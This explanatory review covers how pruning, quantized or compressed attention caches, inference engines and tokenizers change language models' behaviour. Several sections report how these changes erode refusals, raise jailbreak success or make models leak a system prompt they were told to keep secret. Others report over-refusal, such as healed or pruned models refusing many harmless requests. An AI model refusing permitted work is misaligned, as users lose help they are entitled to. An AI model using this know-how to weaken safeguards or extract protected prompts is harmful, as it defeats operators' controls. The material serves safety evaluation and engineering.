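Depth pruning removes whole layers and saves memory and time on any chip. Each layer only updates the internal state it receives, so an engineer can delete one and pass its input straight to the next. A common rule is to delete the layers that change the state least, where change is measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output states.

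Rules for choosing which layers to remove are shortcuts, because there are 35,960 ways to remove four layers out of 32, too many to test routinely. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) made the search manageable by grouping layers in pairs, and tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models. Removing nearby layers together usually did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The best set of layers to remove also changed when a simple repair followed the pruning, so relying on a score calculated on the unrepaired model can mean removing the wrong layers.

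### Ordinary pruning

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three pruned models with 7 to 8 billion weights on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. Pruning lowered the average of the four scores in nearly every case, usually by more than 4-bit quantization did. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 55.2% before compression, between 51.6% and 54.2% after pruning, and 54.8% and 55.3% after 4-bit quantization with AWQ and GPTQ respectively. Storing weights in 4 bits also saves more memory than removing half of them can, so there is a strong case for quantization over pruning.

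Individual scores can change much more than the averages. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its average score fell by only 4 points, but its ethics score dropped from 81.3% to 59.6% and its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%. The pruned model probably did not become fairer in any useful sense, given how much it lost elsewhere.

Rath and Maliakkal tested for stereotypes with 12,148 BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Removing half of Mistral 7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Random guessing would give 33%. They conclude that the better pruning method is more dangerous because it hides the damage. Their other two models don't support this at the same level of pruning. Wanda left the share of stereotyped answers almost unchanged in Gemma 2 9B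 and Phi-3.5 mini, although perplexity rose by 47% and 28%. In Phi, magnitude pruning did far more harm, pushing the answers to roughly chance level. The safer conclusion is that the size of a rise in perplexity is a poor predictor of how much bias changes.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that moderate pruning with Wanda, an ordinary pruning method, made three older chat models more resistant to jailbreaks while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The size of the benefit depended on how safe the model was before pruning.

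### Removing layers, then retraining

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models, choosing the layers that changed the internal state least. They then gave each model 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound unsafe. Pruning lowered every model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts, from a range of 66% to 97% to a range of 29% to 51%.

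This is good evidence that refusals became rarer, because the phrase matching used to count them agreed with a human annotator on 92% of a sample of 240 replies. It is weaker evidence that the models became more dangerous, because nobody checked whether the other replies contained anything harmful. The pruned models had lost nearly all their ability to do school math or call software tools correctly, so some of the replies that replaced refusals may have been useless text.

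The usual remedy is a short round of further training, called healing. In the experiment shown in the table, the original model wrote replies to prompts in six categories, one of which mixed harmful and harmless requests. The pruned model then trained on about a million tokens of this material. The table gives scores as a percentage of the original model's. The safety score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that answers every prompt gets half the maximum score.

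| Model | Layers removed | Safety score, before and after healing | Math score, before and after healing | Harmless prompts refused after healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 75%, 104% | 7%, 38% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 80%, 96% | 0%, 21% | 59% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 77%, 104% | 6%, 15% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 85%, 96% | 2%, 21% | 16% |

Safety recovered almost completely, but training on 4.48 million tokens brought math up to only 29% to 58% of the original score. The training prompts closely resembled the test questions, so recovery on other material could be worse.

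The healed models also reproduced their teachers' faults. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones, and healing restored this excessive caution. When an automated planner chose the training mixture instead, it left out all the safety examples, and the resulting model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its combined safety score was still 99% of the original's, higher than that of the version in the table, so a tester who saw only that score would have missed the large change in which prompts the model refuses.

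### Pruning to increase or protect refusal

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used pruning to make models safer. They collected safe and unsafe replies from Mistral 7B and calculated a version of the Wanda score for each weight on both sets, counting only the tokens of the reply. The weights to remove were those with a high ratio:

contrast = importance in unsafe replies / importance in safe replies

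In one experiment, researchers pruned a model one component at a time, compared several sequences of removals, and stopped once about 3% of its weights were gone. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and its share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%.

The method also doubled refusals of harmless requests, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and lowered the quality of ordinary replies, as rated by another model, from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Part of the gain in safety therefore comes from refusing more requests of every kind. But in a Llama 3 model whose safeguards had been weakened by fine-tuning, the same method cut unsafe replies from 20.2% to 3.7% and also cut refusals of harmless requests from 43.0% to 24.3%, so broader refusal isn't the whole explanation. Removing 3% of Mistral's weights evenly in a single pass worked much less well,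 leaving 11.2% of replies unsafe and reducing quality to 2.70.

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) aimed more modestly to save computation while losing fewer refusals. Their method keeps the full weight file and chooses which parts of the calculation to skip for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small portion of the input through a few layers and compares the activity with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the method protects the channels (groups of weights that share an input) that were most active on harmful prompts from being skipped.

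With 30% of channels skipped, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak collection when pruned with the protection, 38% when pruned the same way without it, and 32% under random pruning. The study gives no refusal rate for the unpruned model, so the result shows only that the protected method keeps more refusals than the other two. Some accuracy figures also differ between the paper's text and its table, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

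### Why the selection rule matters

The simple model used earlier for rounding errors also applies here. Removing weight *wᵢ* is the same as adding an error of −*wᵢ*, so

shift in compliance ≈ −Σ *s*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, summed over the removed weights

where *s*ᵢ is again the sensitivity of weight *i*. Take the first row of the example matrix and the sensitivities invented earlier (−1, 2, 1 and −3). Magnitude pruning changes compliance by +0.24 and Wanda by +0.74. Removing only the third weight changes it by −0.68.

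Neither magnitude nor Wanda uses *s*ᵢ, so their effects on refusal are incidental. They can strengthen or weaken it, as the studies of ordinary pruning found. Wanda's sample text, like that of AWQ and GPTQ, is usually ordinary writing, so a weight that matters only for refusals may look unimportant. The contrast score favors weights that are more active in unsafe replies, and removing many of them tends to shift behavior in one direction. The formula is only a rough guide for changes this large and is least reliable for whole layers, because the effect of removing one depends on which others remain.

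### Where refusal sits in the weights

If removing 3% of the weights can transform a model's refusals, the relevant weights can't be spread evenly. To locate them, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into versions of the same models without that training. They tested one pair of models on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Copying all the MLP weights made the other model refuse 61 of the prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8.

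Within the MLPs, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful four-layer block in all six searches across two pairs of models. But on the set of 100 prompts, copying that block alone produced only 13 refusals. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64, and adding the last one reduced this to 61. Refusal is thus concentrated in certain layers, but it also depends on how the blocks work together. The model with all the copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

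In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced refusal by removing weights. In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, they located it in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the depth. This is compatible with the weak result from copying a single block, because removal tests whether refusal needs certain weights, while copying tests whether those weights are enough to produce it.

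The ability to write harmful answers depended on only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, scattered over much of the network. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers even when a jailbreak got past the model's refusals. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge was still there.

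Safety training seems to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmful answers by at most 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B before safety training and 92.2% after it, while losing no more than 5 points on a trivia test. Even after safety training, the separation was incomplete. The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%.

Developers may be able to spread refusal across more of a model's neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons most important for safety during fine-tuning while training the rest of the model to take over their role. In tests on four models, this reduced the success rate of some later attacks by up to 90% and left general abilities largely intact.

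## What new inference code changes when the weights stay the same

Quantization and pruning alter the weight file, but a model's replies may also change when an operator loads the same file into different software. This can happen for three reasons. The new software may have different default settings, such as one that adds an extra marker to the prompt. It may do the same calculation in another order or at another precision. Or it may have a bug that makes it calculate the wrong thing.

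The cause of a change in behavior matters to anyone who has to rebuild a model's software. An engineer can copy a known default and fix a defect once it is found, but almost every new chip and kernel introduces small differences in arithmetic.

### Five engines against a reference

Pape and colleagues ran five open models in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared the results with those from Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library. They loaded every model in FP16, applied the chat template themselves, sent one prompt at a time to the same type of GPU and used greedy decoding. The models had 4 to 30 billion weights, and two write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

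The tests were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Test | Reference | Lowest | Highest | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 90.8 | 90.5 (three engines) | 90.8 (reference) | 0.4 |
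| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 35.9 | 34.8 (vLLM) | 38.9 (llama.cpp) | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84.2 | 74.3 (Ollama) | 84.5 (LMDeploy) | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 78.5 | 61.9 (Ollama) | 78.5 (reference) | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA | 33.3 | 27.3 (Ollama) | 35.9 (LMDeploy) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | LiveCodeBench | 61.7 | 56.0 (Ollama) | 61.7 (reference) | 5.7 |

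Ollama produced the largest gaps, but for another model, Qwen3 30B, it had the best average rank of the six implementations. The reference ranked best overall but was alone in first place in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

More answers changed than you would guess from the scores. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's final answer in Ollama differed from the reference on 27.4% of questions, or more than 360 of 1,319. On GPQA, its replies in Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter, so it reasoned much more briefly before answering.

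These changes seldom affected which model scored higher, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The clearest exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points above DeepSeek in the reference and 0.5 points below it in LMDeploy.

### Hidden defaults

The largest gaps came mostly from two settings. One is whether the engine adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already include this token, so an engine that adds its own gives the model two. Ollama adds one even in its "raw" mode, which is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy adds one for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B doesn't have this problem because its template doesn't use the token.

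The other setting is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1. In the usual version of this rule, if a token has already appeared and its score is positive, the engine divides that score by the penalty. Suppose a math solution has already mentioned 12 but not 13, and the model now gives "12" a score of 22 and "13" a score of 20.5. The penalty lowers the score of "12" to 20, so greedy decoding picks "13". Math solutions often repeat numbers, so the rule can easily cause errors. The penalty changes the score by 2 in this example, while switching TinyLlama between 16-bit formats changes a typical score by about 0.026.

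Pape and colleagues corrected one setting at a time and measured GSM8K accuracy again.

| Model and engine | As shipped | Without the extra marker | Without the penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, Ollama | 61.9% | 69.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B, LMDeploy | 73.5% | 78.2% | not tested | 78.5% |

In LMDeploy, removing the marker closed nearly the whole gap. With that correction, the reference and the four engines other than Ollama all score within 0.3 points of each other on this model. For DeepSeek in Ollama, the two gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap.

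The size of these effects depends on the model and the task. Removing the penalty raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by only 1.5 points. For Qwen3 4B, it changed some individual answers but did not change accuracy on either test.

Hidden defaults may also explain the 8.9-point range in DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreaks. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on the math and science tests, so it isn't clear how much of that range a user could remove by correcting the settings. The range is also the gap between the highest and lowest results from six implementations, and two engines picked at random would usually differ by less. The choice of engine mattered much less for Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted nearly all of the attacks in every engine. In vLLM, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Llama and 51.8% against DeepSeek. A model that complies with about half of all attacks is probably close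 to the line between complying and refusing on many more prompts, so a change of software can alter more of its responses.

### Different arithmetic

Even when the prompts and settings match, the engines calculate differently. One reason is prefix caching, in which an engine saves intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces instead of all at once, which changes the order of addition. Another reason is CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays to save time. llama.cpp and Ollama also add up products in FP32 even when the model is in FP16, so they round less often than engines that stay in FP16.

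The table shows how GPQA accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Pape and colleagues switched off one optimization at a time. For LMDeploy, they made the engine break ties between equal scores the way PyTorch does.

| Engine and change | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, no prefix caching | +1.0 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| llama.cpp, no prefix caching | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
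| SGLang, no prefix caching | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| vLLM, no prefix caching | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| SGLang, no CUDA graphs | +1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| vLLM, no CUDA graphs | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| LMDeploy, PyTorch's tie-breaking | 0.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

No optimization consistently helped or hurt. Even llama.cpp's prefix caching, which looks consistent here, had the opposite effect on two of the three models on GSM8K. GPQA has only 198 questions, so 0.5 points is one question and 3.5 points is seven. As with the refusal counts earlier, chance alone could explain differences this small, since 50 random changes would typically leave a net change of about seven. On GSM8K, which has many more questions, the same optimizations moved accuracy by about 1 point at most.

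Different arithmetic mainly produces churn, while a wrong default can produce a real shift. Pape and colleagues also compared the engines layer by layer and found that small differences built up through the network until they changed a token. No single layer caused the change.

Neither the type of GPU nor the sampling method explains the gaps between engines. The spread for DeepSeek on GSM8K was 17.2 points on a different type of GPU, compared with 16.6 on the original, and it barely changed with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

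An operator could avoid most of these differences by running the reference library, but it is slow. Running Qwen3 30B with one request at a time, it produced 12 tokens per second, while SGLang produced 137. Researchers use the faster engines too, often without saying which one. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers published without code, only 36% named the engine.

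### Which combinations of model and software agree

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian and colleagues tested smaller models in more conditions. They ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights in five frameworks, on six tests of factual knowledge and social bias. They again used the Transformers library, called directly, as the reference. Two of the other frameworks, Hugging Face's pipeline and LangChain, wrap the same library, so they should do the same arithmetic.

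The table gives the average difference from the reference under greedy decoding, in points on a 100-point scale. The number in brackets is how many of the 11 measures differed significantly.

| Framework | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
| vLLM | 0.1 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 2.5 (10) |
| LangChain | 4.9 (6) | 0.2 (2) | 0.9 (8) |
| Ollama | 5.5 (9) | 1.0 (4) | 1.1 (7) |

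A completely separate engine can therefore match the reference very closely, as vLLM did for Llama and Gemma. LangChain, a thin layer around the reference, used the same engine and weights but departed from it because it formatted the prompt differently. For Llama, this had almost as large an effect as switching to Ollama.

A difference in default repetition penalties is at least as likely to explain part of vLLM's divergence on Qwen as the kernels to which Masoudian and colleagues attribute it. According to their list of default settings, the reference library applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 to Qwen but none to Llama or Gemma, while vLLM applies none to any of them. vLLM diverged only on Qwen, where the defaults differed. They say they fixed the temperature, random seed and length limit for the greedy runs, but they don't mention fixing the penalty.

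The penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In another set of runs, which all used random sampling and a penalty of 1.1, vLLM still differed from the reference on 8 of the 11 measures for Qwen, though the effect was about half as large.

The same study estimates how much of the variation between frameworks remains when users control the settings. For each model and test, it calculated the variance of the scores across the five frameworks. This variance averaged 0.00190 with each framework's defaults and 0.00074, or 39% as much, under greedy decoding. The other 61% came from random sampling and from defaults such as the length limit. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face tools after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

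The 39% can't be attributed to arithmetic alone, because the greedy runs still included LangChain's different prompts, Ollama's separately converted weight file and possibly the mismatched penalty. Masoudian and colleagues also caution that engine and settings interact, so the two shares can't be fully separated.

They conclude that factual tests are more sensitive to the choice of framework than bias tests. With default settings, the average difference between frameworks was 4.2 to 7.9 points on factual tests and 0.4 to 3.8 on bias tests. For Gemma and Qwen, the length limit explains almost all of the difference on factual tests, which fell to 0.4 and 0.8 points when every framework could write 256 tokens. Llama's rose from 7.9 to 9.5, so other settings must have mattered. Under greedy decoding, the pattern reversed for Llama and Gemma, which diverged more on the bias tests. The evidence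 doesn't support a general rule that the choice of framework affects knowledge more than bias.

### Compressing the attention cache

Some operators deliberately make the arithmetic less exact to save memory. A common target is the key-value (KV) cache. For every token it has read, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer calculates a third list, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. The closer a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result:

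output = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *q* is the query, *K* and *V* are the tables of stored keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one.

The cache grows with every token. For Llama 3.1 8B in 16-bit precision, it takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token conversation needs 13 GB, nearly as much as the model's 16 GB of weights. An engine can shrink the cache by storing each entry in fewer bits or by deleting the entries for some tokens.

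*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* mainly measures the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The 15.2% loss in Mistral 7B reported earlier came from a 4-bit cache. With the same cache size, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals on AdvBench, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3%. Gemma 2 9B lost almost none at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits.

This measure leaves out prompts that go from compliance to refusal, so it can rise even if the overall refusal rate stays the same. That could matter for the smaller losses but not for losses near 90%.

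The largest losses have a different weakness as evidence about safety, because many of the refusals Qwen lost at 4 bits may simply reflect a broken model, which any quality check would catch. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity was already about 1,800 times its normal level, and the share of ordinary instructions it followed correctly had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral's smaller loss is more worrying because its perplexity barely changed. Llama, by contrast, lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits even though its perplexity had risen to 31.

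An ordinary server setting can also make a model lose refusals. vLLM can store the cache in either of two 8-bit floating-point formats. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the format that has two mantissa bits and 7.1% with the one that has three. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, it lost only 0.2%. All three formats use 8 bits, so the number of bits is not enough to judge a cache format's risk.

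Xu and colleagues trace many of the losses to scale factors. Suppose one position (or channel) in the keys varies over a range of 60, and another, which matters for refusal, varies over a range of 2. A 4-bit code has 15 steps. If both channels share one scale, each step is 4 wide, and nearly all the detail in the second channel disappears. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of 0.13. To find out whether this is what goes wrong in a given model, they quantize its most sensitive layer in both ways and calculate

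reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

The reduction was 100% for Gemma 2 9B, and finer scales, one for every 64 channels, reduced its losses at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. The reduction was 54.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and the finer scales barely helped. Qwen's weakness was concentrated in the first layers, and quantizing only the first layer to 3 bits had removed 68.8% of its refusals. Keeping the cache of the first two layers in 16 bits reduced its losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. Mistral's weakness was spread over many layers, and the best repair removed only about half of its losses.

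Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with five rules for deleting cache entries, using prompts with several instructions. As more of the cache was deleted, the models stopped following some instructions much sooner than others. Which instructions they stopped following first depended on the rule and the model.

The researchers' main example is a system prompt, the standing text that an operator puts before every conversation. It began with an instruction to keep the prompt secret, then one about how to reply. The researchers compressed only this text in the cache, then asked the models to reveal it. With the full cache, the models mostly did not reveal it. As the cache shrank, they revealed more of the text while still following the instruction about how to reply. At the most extreme compression they revealed less, because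 too little of the text was left in the cache to repeat.

The deletion rules had removed more of the first instruction than of the second. When the researchers put the secrecy instruction last, the models became much worse at following the other instruction. Deleting more evenly from both instructions reduced the leaks with little harm to the model's other behavior, and so did protecting a hand-picked list of keywords.

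This kind of fault could easily escape a standard safety test. Many of a deployed model's safety rules are in its system prompt, and a test that sends short, single requests without a system prompt would never reveal that the engine had deleted part of it. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that heavy deletion can also weaken the model's own safety training while accuracy on ordinary tasks holds up. The paper's remedy uses patterns in the keys that are typical of harmful prompts to adjust the rule for choosing which tokens to keep, but it makes the model slightly less useful.

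### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The third cause, a defect, can be much harder to find than a wrong setting. Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse replies. Anthropic runs these models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Its report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

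The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that had happened, a user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

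The second fault, which began on August 25, was a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude normally uses top-p sampling, in which the engine keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, discards the rest and picks at random from those it kept. The fault developed as follows:

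1. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's processor works natively in FP32. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates the engine's code for the chip) moved some operations to FP32.
2. Different operations were now using slightly different versions of the same probabilities. Suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.5012, and another looks for tokens with at least that probability in a BF16 list. BF16 stores 0.5012 as 0.5, so the best token fails the test. This example is invented, but the real mismatch likewise made the most probable token disappear at times.
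3. Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code to correct the mismatch. They believed that this dealt with the cause, so they removed the workaround.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the engine used an approximate method, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

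The fault depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower, and moved more of the calculation to FP32.

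Ordinary rounding can change which token the model picks only when the top candidates are close, but a bug that drops the best token can change the pick even when that token was far ahead. A response that would almost certainly have begun as a refusal could then start with a different word. Anthropic didn't report any effect on refusals, though, and the known symptoms were errors in quality.

The company's tests missed all three faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a reply with one bad token may still reach the right answer. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts accuracy on those from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by about 0.3 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that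 had gone wrong. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public notice of September 9, still listed only two faults.

Anthropic responded mainly by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the servers that customers use. Some engineers thought this missed the point. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is partly fair for the third fault. A test could have compared the approximate method's results with the exact ones without judging the quality of a reply, but it would have found this fault only if it had tried the right batch sizes and configurations.

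### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had gotten worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company says the inference layer, which runs the model itself, was unaffected.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks before it acts. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic told users about the change in Claude Code and let them reverse it, but most kept the new default. After further complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

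The second was a defect in caching. Claude normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so that it can tell why it made each change to a program. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A mistake in the code repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users saw it repeat itself and choose tools oddly. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.

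The third change added an instruction to the system prompt, telling Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Anthropic released it on April 16, after weeks of testing had found no harm. It then ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

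The caching mistake had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. It occurred only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where Anthropic's engineers might have seen it. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

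According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, who was outside Anthropic, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These changes in how an agent works are closer to what people mean by a model's tendencies than a difference of a few points on a math test. But her data came from everyday use, in which the tasks and the software were changing together, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference each of Anthropic's three changes caused.

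## What a changed tokenizer or chat template does

The tokenizer and the chat template determine which token numbers the model receives, so changing either can alter a reply even when the weights and the arithmetic stay the same.

### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a BPE tokenizer starts from single bytes, which in English text are letters and punctuation marks. A program finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text and joins it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary, the list of all tokens, reaches a chosen size.

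Suppose the collection contains "lock" five times, "pick" four times, "long" three times and "clock" twice:

1. The pair c + k occurs 11 times, more than any other, so "ck" becomes a token.
2. The pair l + o occurs 10 times, so "lo" becomes a token.
3. The pair lo + ck now occurs 7 times, so "lock" becomes a token.

To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order. The word "lock" becomes one token, and "clock" becomes c + lock. The vocabulary also allows lo + ck or l + o + c + k for "lock", but the rule never produces those splits. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives a real example from Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "penguin" into p + enguin, although peng and uin are also in its vocabulary.

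Tokenization involves no rounding, so two correct versions of a tokenizer give the same token IDs on any machine, as long as they prepare the text the same way. According to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), some tokenizers first split long numbers into groups of three digits, while others split them into single digits. Some also convert unusual characters to plain ones.

### Why the weights depend on the numbering

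Each token number selects a row of weights, called the token's vector. Suppose "lock" is number 500 and "cake" is number 501, and a new tokenizer swaps them. The question "How do I pick a lock?" now reaches the model as "How do I pick a cake?" The words are swapped in the output too, because the engine prints "lock" when the model gives its highest score to position 501. If the new tokenizer reassigns all the numbers, both the input and the output become nonsense.

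Token numbering is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two tokens' numbers and also swaps their rows in the input and output weights, the model treats every text as before, except perhaps where an inference engine breaks exact ties by token number. The new weight file would fail a checksum even though the model's behavior is unchanged, whereas the original weights would pass but be useless with the new numbering.

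Engineers change this part of the system in four main ways.

| Change | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another split, same vocabulary | "lock" becomes lo + ck | Every token has a trained vector, but the sequence is unfamiliar |
| Added tokens | New tokens for common Ukrainian words | The new tokens have no trained vectors |
| Replaced vocabulary | A Mistral model gets Llama's tokenizer | Tokens found only in the new vocabulary have no trained vectors |
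| Altered chat template | A different marker opens the reply | The text around the user's message is unfamiliar |

### Unusual splits of the same text

Removing rarely used tokens to save memory also changes how the tokenizer splits the words that contained them. To measure the effect of such changes, Zheng and colleagues gave chat models 20 English tests with the text split at random or into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six tests in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

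| Model | Tests | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

These shares overstate how robust the models are, because many of the tests are multiple-choice. A model that drops from 80% on four-option questions to the 25% expected from guessing still keeps 31% of its score. Even so, most of the models clearly understood text in a form they had hardly ever seen in training.

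Llama lost about twice as much in the multilingual tests. The tests differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found in their own study that English was comparatively stable. The losses largely remained when the unusual split's token count was within 5% of the standard count, so longer sequences don't explain them.

Splitting text in an unusual way can even improve a model's performance. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Copying the original tokenizer exactly would preserve the lower accuracy.

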